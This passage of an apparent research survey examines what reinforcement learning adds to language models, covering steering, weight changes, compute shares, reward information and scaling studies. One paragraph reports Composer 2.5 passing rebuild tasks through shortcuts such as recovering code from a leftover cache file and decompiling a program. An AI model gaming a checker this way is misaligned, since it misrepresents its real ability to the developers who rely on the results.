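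They did this for nine pairs of models. Four of the trained models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies RL directly to base models. Four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT and then RL. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems that models in seven of the pairs solved, and how much of the gap steering closed.

| Base model | Later training | Base | Steered base | Trained | Gap closed |
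|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models and about 11% for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also teaches new steps. Shi and colleagues' results similarly suggest that imitation adds more new structure than RL.

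The controls support the method. In two RL pairs, the full procedure closed about 77% of the gap, averaged over two benchmarks. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. In the RL pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens, so the base model generated most of the tokens in its solutions without steering.

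However, the trained model had to run alongside the base model and flag every point where their choices differed. That amounts to roughly 50 to 120 well-timed hints in a 1,000-token solution. RL may have taught the model when to take each step, which can be the hardest part of a problem, as it is for a student who can do every operation in algebra but doesn't know which one to try.

Steering also recovered less on harder problems. For the 32-billion-parameter RL model, it closed 94% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 49% on a second set of competition problems. The remaining gap could come from something RL added or from imperfect vectors. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations of RL's gain by intervening on a base model as it attempts hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes what RL adds as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

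Ward and colleagues found the shared backtracking direction in the distilled Llama model, yet steering closed almost none of that model's gap. A base model can share a feature with the model trained from it and still be unable to use that feature to solve problems.

### How many weights RL changes

Another approach is to compare a network's weights, the parameters that determine how each layer transforms its input, before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for publicly released models, counting a weight as unchanged if the two values differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL or preference training such as DPO, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had a long RL run, 86% were unchanged.

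Repeating the training but updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced a nearly identical model that performed at least as well. Most weights seem to stay unchanged mainly because the training text is close to what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses changed more than 90%.

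A change to a small share of the weights can still be large. The 14% of weights that changed in R1-Zero amount to about 94 billion, more than most of the models in these studies contain. The changes were also spread so that they could affect each layer's output in almost every direction. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, for example, changing only the diagonal alters 0.1% of the weights but can alter all 1,000 outputs independently.

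The count also depends on how the computer stores numbers. Most of these models use bfloat16, a format with few digits. Near 0.02, it can represent only values about 0.00012 apart. An RL update might move a weight by 0.000003, so it may take about 20 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes much of the apparent stability to this rounding and to the small learning rates that RL requires. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only exaggerates a real tendency of RL to avoid the weights most important to the pretrained network's structure.

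*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the number of changed weights grows during training. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell and then appeared to settle at around 80%. Counts from short runs may therefore understate how many weights change in longer ones.

### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited how much training could change the model. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave each weight matrix an adjustment that could only recombine that matrix's two strongest components, using fixed random patterns. They trained only 13 numbers, which the matrices shared. Together these numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short sentence.

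Training these 13 parameters with RL raised the model's score on grade-school problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT on the same number of parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

The 76% starting point may exaggerate the gain. In the paper's experiments with harder problems, the same model scores 88.2% on the same benchmark before the experiment's training, so much of the improvement could come from details of prompting or scoring. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, which had probably taught it to write out solutions.

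On six harder benchmarks, training just 13 parameters on competition problems raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. The 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, therefore produced two-thirds of the full gain. Training 196 parameters produced 87% of it. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for similar results, so the method depends heavily on what the model learned earlier.

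An update of 26 bytes can't contain many new facts or procedures, but it could still create a new concept out of existing ones. Suppose a unit in the network adds up two features, each either 0 or 1, and activates when the sum exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the unit from activating when either feature is present to activating only when both are. If one feature means "this result looks wrong" and the other means "another method is available", changing that one number creates a signal for when to switch methods.

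Small updates are strong evidence that RL added little information in these experiments, but much weaker evidence that it added no concepts. A model can gain a general procedure by combining parts it already has, as the model that learned to nest string functions did.

### Features that appear during RL

Some studies report features that seem to belong only to the RL-trained model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had trained to call software tools. Strengthening a single feature in the RL-trained model made it name a correct tool 65 percentage points more often on 40 test prompts.

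The researchers also passed the base model's activations through 48 different crosscoders, which rebuilt them using features learned from both models. The base model then named a correct tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from zero, but it never produced the required format for a tool call. The choice of tool seems to depend partly on features the models share, while the format depends on features specific to the RL-trained model. Many of the most distinctive features responded to the fixed template of a tool call. These features may be new, but learning a template is much less significant than learning a new way to reason.

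In most of these crosscoders, the researchers also reserved a fixed share of the features, between 3% and 10%, for each model. A feature's place in the RL-trained model's share therefore doesn't prove that RL created it.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks features through RL training and finds that the changes depend on problem difficulty. Easy problems mainly strengthened features for direct answers and basic computation and weakened those for deliberate reasoning, while problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both computation and multi-step reasoning. However, the study uses the same dictionary of features at every stage, so it can show that a known feature has become more active, but not that the feature is new. It would also miss any new feature that the dictionary lacked.

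### Noticing an injected thought

The best evidence of new structure comes from an ability that nobody trained for. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings, with almost no false alarms. Base models did no better than chance. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* later failed to reproduce the result in another large model.

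*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere, traces the ability in open models. In tests with 500 concepts, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 39% of trials with one and in none without. Its base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so it was not detecting injections.

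The researchers then tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. After SFT, the model gave many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The ability first appeared after DPO, before the final RL stage, so RL on checkable problems (RLVR) did not create it. When the researchers retrained the SFT version on 5,000 preference pairs, DPO produced the ability but SFT on only the preferred responses did not, so the contrast between better and worse responses seems to matter. RLVR also contrasts good attempts with bad ones, but this experiment didn't test whether it has the same effect.

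In Gemma, the ability depends on two groups of features. "Gate" features push the model towards answering "no" by default. Many other features each respond to certain kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the main gate responded much more weakly to injections. This suggests that post-training built a mechanism or greatly strengthened one, rather than just making an existing behaviour more common.

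Even so, 5,000 examples on other subjects are very few to build a mechanism from nothing, so much of it may already have been there. Asking a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it has such a mechanism. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that usually denied noticing anything. Adding a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

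### Short runs and small models

Most of these comparisons use open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with much less RL than frontier models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the main exception, but Mukherjee and colleagues counted its changed weights without examining what they represent. To see whether RL forms features that the base model lacked, researchers would need copies of a large language model saved throughout a long RL run, like those McGrath and colleagues had for AlphaZero, and would need to train new dictionaries at each stage.

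## How much compute goes to RL and how much it teaches

Findings from short RL runs on small models may not hold for frontier models, whose developers use far more compute for RL. How much this difference matters depends on the amount of compute and how much a model can learn from it.

The RL compute share is the fraction of a model's total training compute, in FLOP, that goes to RL. Developers rarely publish it. More often they give GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) or compare post-training with pretraining.

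### What developers have disclosed

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending its context took 119,000, and all of its post-training took 5,000, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL run, which started from the same base model, at 100,000 GPU-hours.

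In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart of its training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart as showing that about as much compute was used for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached that ratio.

The software company Cursor makes its Composer coding models by training existing base models further. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the model received 20 times as much RL as the previous version, and that its post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. Composer 2.5 starts from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and 85% of its total compute went to "additional training and RL", according to Cursor's *Composer* page.

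For most other models, outsiders have to estimate how much compute goes to RL. The table includes two estimates from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Model | Date of figure | What it counts | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | All post-training, GPU-hours | 0.2% | Disclosed |
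| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Oct 2025 | RL, GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2026 | All post-training | Under 5% | Estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models | Jan 2026 | All post-training | About 5% | Estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL | About 100% | xAI's chart, as Ord reads it |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | All post-training | Over 100% | Disclosed |
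| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | Further pretraining and RL | About 570% | Calculated from Cursor's 85% |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

RL's share of training compute can rise without any increase in RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most models before late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It gives a rough example of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, and estimates that the new reasoning techniques could match the resulting performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training would rise from 1% to 10% of pretraining only because less was spent on pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI took advantage of this by scaling up post-training on a smaller model, which is why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

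Several models can also share one base model. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and that later training alone produced 18 months of progress. If so, counting the full pretraining compute again for each model would understate RL's share of OpenAI's combined training compute. They also report that developers feed records of earlier RL runs back into mid-training. A later model may therefore learn by imitation what an earlier one learned through RL, and the compute for this would be counted as mid-training.

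GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the computation, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but at most 20% in RL. If a developer splits its GPU-hours equally between the two, and the chips run at 25% of peak speed in pretraining and 10% in RL, then RL accounts for only 29% of the FLOP.

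The main reason is that RL has to generate rollouts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A common rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6. If chips run at 5% of peak speed while generating and 30% while training, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but two-thirds of the time. Discarding uninformative rollouts raises generation's share of both. Agents also need computers to carry out their tasks on, which GPU-hours don't include. For Composer 2, Cursor ran clusters that could each manage hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

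The training run that produces a released model is a small part of what a company spends on developing it. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over later periods. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Lambert's figure of more than half for post-training and RL refers to the combined compute of two companies, so it is weak evidence of RL's share of the compute for any one model.

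### At most one bit per rollout

When a program marks a rollout right or wrong, that verdict is all the new information the reward provides. Information theory measures it in bits. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries this many bits on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

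A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout, when the success rate is 50%. At a 1% success rate, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only about once in 100 rollouts. Each failure provides just 0.014 bits because failure was expected, so the average is 0.08 bits per rollout.

Imitation provides the most information when the model is unlikely to produce the right answer, which is also when RL provides the least. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, showing it that answer provides −log₂ p bits, which increases as p falls.

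| Probability of the right answer | Bits from a pass/fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

A model that starts by succeeding once in 100,000 attempts therefore learns very little from its rewards until it is fairly good at the task. The table also understates the advantage of imitation, which provides information at every token, whereas a rollout of thousands of tokens may earn a single reward.

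*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) compares how much information a model gains per token from pretraining and from RL. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that already predicts text well gains only about 3 bits from each new token. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, so a pass/fail reward, which carries at most 1 bit, gives it less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens on software tasks that take people more than an hour, which would reduce the figure to less than a millionth of a bit per token.

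DeepSeek's figures allow a similar comparison for an actual model. At 3 bits per token, 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining offered about 44 trillion bits, or 17 million per GPU-hour. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts offered at most 5.3 million bits, or 53 per GPU-hour. Pretraining therefore offered about 300,000 times as much information per GPU-hour.

### Does RL need much capacity?

If RL provides so little information, a model should need very few trainable parameters to learn it. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small addition to it. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the addition is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

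Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, and found that rank-1 LoRA did as well as training every weight. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 LoRA had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. But in SFT on larger datasets, low-rank LoRA did worse than training every weight once it ran out of capacity. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's results.

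This fits the earlier experiment in which RL on just 13 numbers produced two-thirds of the full gain. The limited information in rewards also restricts which new things RL can teach. R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits would fill a text file about as long as a novel, which is far too little for the facts in an encyclopaedia but plenty for short procedures. This limit is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that RL can teach facts than to doubt that it can teach skills.

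### Some bits are worth more than others

Ord acknowledges that the calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that some bits of information are more useful than others. For example, the exact wording of a hasty online comment contains many bits that hardly anyone needs, while success or failure at a task is always relevant to that task.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that calls itself speculative, develops this into a reply to Ord and Dwarkesh Patel. It observes that RL can noticeably improve a model within ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. It argues that this is because most of the information in pretraining goes toward predicting text and improves any particular task only incidentally, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task itself.

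The post's evidence is that RL often outperforms repeated SFT on the model's own successful solutions, even though SFT provides a training signal at every token. This is a weak test of the explanation because the model wrote those solutions itself, so the only new information in them is which attempts passed, and that comes from the same checker RL uses. Comparing RL with SFT on solutions from another source would be a better test.

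The post agrees with Patel that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a useful level. It adds that RL works when the trained model is only a few bits away from the base model, and that RL could not teach a language from scratch. On this view, mid-training makes successes more common and leaves less for RL to teach. This is close to the elicitation view, except that a few bits could also be enough to combine existing skills into a new one.

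### Getting more from each rollout

Developers can keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, where rewards carry little information. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, and performance levelled off at a higher score than when they kept every problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes selecting and creating harder tasks during training as the model began to solve most of the existing ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again.

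Suitable tasks can be expensive. Kourabi and Patel report that a simulated website for training agents often costs about $20,000, and that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Harder tasks also tend to need longer rollouts, so bits per token can fall even if the success rate stays at 50%.

The reward can also teach the wrong behavior. While rebuilding a deleted feature, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the missing code from it. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. The checker passed both attempts. Unless the developers notice such shortcuts, RL teaches the model to use them.

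More detailed feedback can raise the one-bit limit. A score with eleven equally likely levels carries about 3.5 bits, though Ord doubts that a model can use more than a few bits even from a very fine-grained score.

When training Composer 2.5, Cursor added written feedback at particular points in a rollout. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist but still completes the task after hundreds of other steps, the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistake and records how this changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the list. This provides information about every token in that step, but it is a form of distillation rather than ordinary RL. The teacher is the same model with a hint.

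### How much does more RL help?

Ord also used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns on RL compute. A 100-fold increase in o1's RL compute raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The second improvement was almost twice as large, so Ord concludes that matching it through RL would require 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

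OpenAI increased pretraining compute about 100 times with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers estimate that matching one such jump takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. By Ord's conversion, matching it through RL would take a million times as much RL compute.

Early increases in RL compute added little to the total because RL began as a tiny part of training. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI made a similar point in September 2025, when it expected the rapid growth of post-training compute to last not much more than a year.

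Ord also argues that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought well. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its likely base model, and most of its advantage came from that extra length. But the base model might not have benefited from writing that much, so learning to make progress over a very long solution could itself be a new skill.

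Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates rest on a few points read off charts, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' study, for instance, the best method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

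Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by enabling longer solutions. But it also says that RL has let models complete some tasks that earlier models could not, however much computation they used per answer. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as an estimate for one company's early methods on one benchmark.

A low number of bits per FLOP would not by itself explain such poor returns. If RL always provided a thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, each improvement would take 1,000 times as much compute, but doubling the compute could still help just as much. Returns would worsen faster than in pretraining only if information per FLOP also fell faster during training, which might happen as tasks get longer.

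### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance improves with RL compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They described its average success rate R after C GPU-hours with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling the rate approaches, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain. B determines how steep the curve is. The ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come is (C/C_mid)^B, so if B is 2, doubling the compute quadruples this ratio.

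Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and makes half of its gain in the first 2,000 GPU-hours. With B at 2, it reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000, 57.6% after 8,000 and 59.4% after 16,000. The last doubling takes another 8,000 GPU-hours and adds less than two percentage points.

The formula predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. The run used ScaleRL, a recipe they had assembled from existing methods that did well in smaller tests.

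The ceiling depended on the training setup as well as the base model. Calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. When RL stops improving a model, the cause may therefore be a poor method, a short length limit or a weak base model.

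The formula also assumes a fixed set of training problems, and Khatri and colleagues trained on theirs repeatedly. Harder or more varied problems could change the ceiling. Since the curves track average success, they can't show whether the model solved problems that the base model couldn't.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a similar curve can appear even if RL adds no new strategies. In the model, the network first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes useful strategies more likely. If each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of selecting the right strategy by the same factor, the probability of selecting it follows an S-shaped curve. Cheng and colleagues find that such curves can predict later performance, but how reliably they do so depends on the training data and the kind of task.

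Their experiments also bear on Ord's suggestion that RL teaches narrow skills because it provides so little information. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, using about 1.6 million rollouts, which provide at most 1.6 million bits of reward. On BoxNet, a non-mathematical task, the share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. But the model got worse at some other tasks, and a Gemma model trained on the same problems often changed in the opposite direction. A small amount of reward can therefore change performance on tasks very different from the training problems, but the changes are hard to predict.

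### RL on a better base

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor tested whether more pretraining makes later RL more effective. Its researchers continued pretraining a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on code with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same short round of SFT and the same RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

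However, the test covered only three versions of one model. It also compared them after a fixed number of RL steps, so the better versions may have learned faster without having a higher maximum performance. The result does not settle how developers should divide compute between pretraining and RL.

During Cursor's RL training of Composer 2, both the model's average score and its best result from several attempts improved. Cursor's report concludes that RL expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, suggests that the model was learning new solution paths. The improvement is evidence against the idea that RL always trades variety for reliability. But the best of several attempts also improves when a solution the model already found occasionally becomes more common, so the result doesn't show that the paths were new.

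## What happens when RL takes a larger share of compute

Most experiments on RL start from one finished base model and vary only the training that follows, so they can't show what a developer gains or loses by moving compute from pretraining to RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both stages together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can already play it reasonably well, and the same experiment on large language models would cost far too much.

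### Varying both stages in chess

Shen and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the moves in human chess games from Lichess. Each move took four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a flag for special cases such as check.

The SFT data covered 33,000 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, a separate chess model proposed dozens of continuations, and a program listed them and picked the best one. The models learned to write such a list and then play the chosen line, so their chains of thought contain chess moves and no words.

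Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution, and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained models on puzzles at five levels of difficulty, but left the hardest level out of the main scores because the models rarely solved those puzzles.

The split between pretraining and RL that gave the best pass@1 depended on the total compute budget. With a small budget, the best split was almost all pretraining, because extra RL could not make up for weak pretraining. As the budget grew, the best RL share for the 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32%.

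Part of that rise may come from holding the model's size fixed. A very small model soon gains little from pretraining on more games, so extra compute is better spent on RL. A developer with a larger budget would normally train a larger model. When Shen and colleagues used a formula fitted to their runs to increase model size with the budget, the best RL share rose only from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million.

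Both results are about success on the first attempt. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, rose during RL for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 further than the same amount of RL did. A developer who wanted the model to solve a wider range of puzzles would therefore have chosen a smaller RL share than one who wanted reliable answers.

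### One formula for pretraining and RL

Shen and colleagues summarise their runs in a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of medium-hard puzzles the model solves on the first attempt. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and L is the model's loss on unseen human games after pretraining. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. The function f gives R when C_RL equals C_ref, and the function g gives the change in R for each tenfold increase in C_RL. If g is 0.04, R is four percentage points lower with a tenth of the reference compute than with the full amount.

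Small differences in pretraining loss can greatly change how well a model scores after RL. According to the fitted curves, a model with a loss of 0.50 solves about 10% of these puzzles before RL and 24% after the reference amount of RL. A model with a loss of 0.45 solves about 17% before and 43% after. Better pretraining raised the starting score and nearly doubled the gain from RL, from 14 to 26 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also produced a larger gain in models pretrained on more tokens.

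Pretraining loss predicted the score better as RL continued. If enough RL could make a model's score independent of its pretraining, the prediction should have become worse. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to −0.99 at 10^20, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher. The 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show signs of levelling off. Their estimated ceilings on RL ranged from 12% to 47%, and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

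Shen and colleagues found a similar result in mathematics. They pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text and saved 14 copies at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They gave each copy the same SFT and then RL. The copies with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. But the researchers tested only one model size, measured only pass@1, and did not look for the best share of compute to give RL.

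The formula is a poor guide to frontier budgets. When Shen and colleagues fitted it without the 680-million-parameter runs, its predictions for those runs were off by about five percentage points, even though that model is only a few times larger than the next largest. Training a frontier model takes roughly a million times as much compute as their largest runs.

The formula's shape also favours RL at large budgets. Pretraining loss can't fall below a certain minimum, so f has a ceiling, while the RL term grows without limit, by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute. The best RL share in the formula therefore tends to rise at large enough budgets, whether or not it does in real models. Shen and colleagues warn against reading the formula as evidence that RL's gains are unlimited.

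### Which moves became more likely

Shen and colleagues also measured which chess moves RL made more or less likely. They sampled 128 chains of thought per puzzle from one 50-million-parameter model, before and during RL, and averaged the probability of each legal move across the chains.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves already in the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already ranked highly, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. These opposing effects help explain why pass@16 hardly improved.

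These changes were more selective than the uniform sharpening that comes from lowering the temperature, at least in this model. Raising all the pre-RL move probabilities to the single best-fitting power explained only about 17% of the difference RL made. Fitting a separate power for each position typically explained about 49%.

"Tail discovery" is weaker evidence of new knowledge than its name suggests, because 5% is a generous definition of rare. A move with a probability of 5% turns up at least once in 64 samples about 96% of the time. Shen and colleagues don't break the category down further, so a move with a probability of 4% counts the same as one with a probability of one in a million. Sampling 128 chains of thought also can't reliably identify the rarest moves. If one chain in 1,000 leads to a certain move, a sample of 128 misses it 88% of the time. They give one striking example,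 in which pretraining put about 95% of the probability on a wrong move and RL eventually made the right move the most likely. However, SFT had already spread the probability over many moves before RL began.

If a solution needs four moves that each have a probability of 4%, the model still finds it only about once in 390,000 attempts. RL could let the model find it in far fewer attempts by making each move common. Pass@16 stayed flat, which suggests that this didn't happen often enough to outweigh the solutions that RL made rarer.

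### Would more RL teach more concepts?

The experiment shows that a larger RL share can be worthwhile, but that alone doesn't mean a larger share teaches more. The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. More RL moves a model further from where it started.
2. Developers spend the extra compute on new and longer tasks.
3. RL environments supply information that text doesn't contain.
4. The model succeeds often enough for RL to have something to reward.

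### Does more RL take a model further?

An RL run can look like pure elicitation for thousands of updates and then change. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer on an invented grammar with rules such as "ae" shortens to "c" and "bc" shortens to "a". In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to the correct single symbol within 256 tokens. The harder problems took too many steps to fit, so the model had to merge steps, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", a shortcut it had never seen in pretraining.

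For about the first 5,000 updates, RL mostly made the ordinary steps more reliable. Merged steps then became more common, and after about 12,500 updates they outnumbered ordinary ones. Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, so its average success rate was probably below one in 11,000. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

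Results from the first 5,000 updates of this run would have suggested that RL only strengthened behaviors the model already had, so it is risky to rely too much on short runs, such as those of 150 to 450 steps in the best-known pass@k comparison. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B learned to combine steps correctly when simplifying logic circuits, and used these combined steps on a type of circuit that had not required them in training. In both cases, though, the new procedures were compressed versions of steps the model could already perform.

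In language models, the later part of a run is harder to interpret. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an RL run with a steep early phase and a slower later one. By the end, the model's solutions no longer resembled its SFT examples. The paper suggests that the model first drew on the SFT data and later went beyond it, but that the later solutions probably came from pretraining. A model's solutions can therefore differ greatly from its SFT examples without being new to the model.

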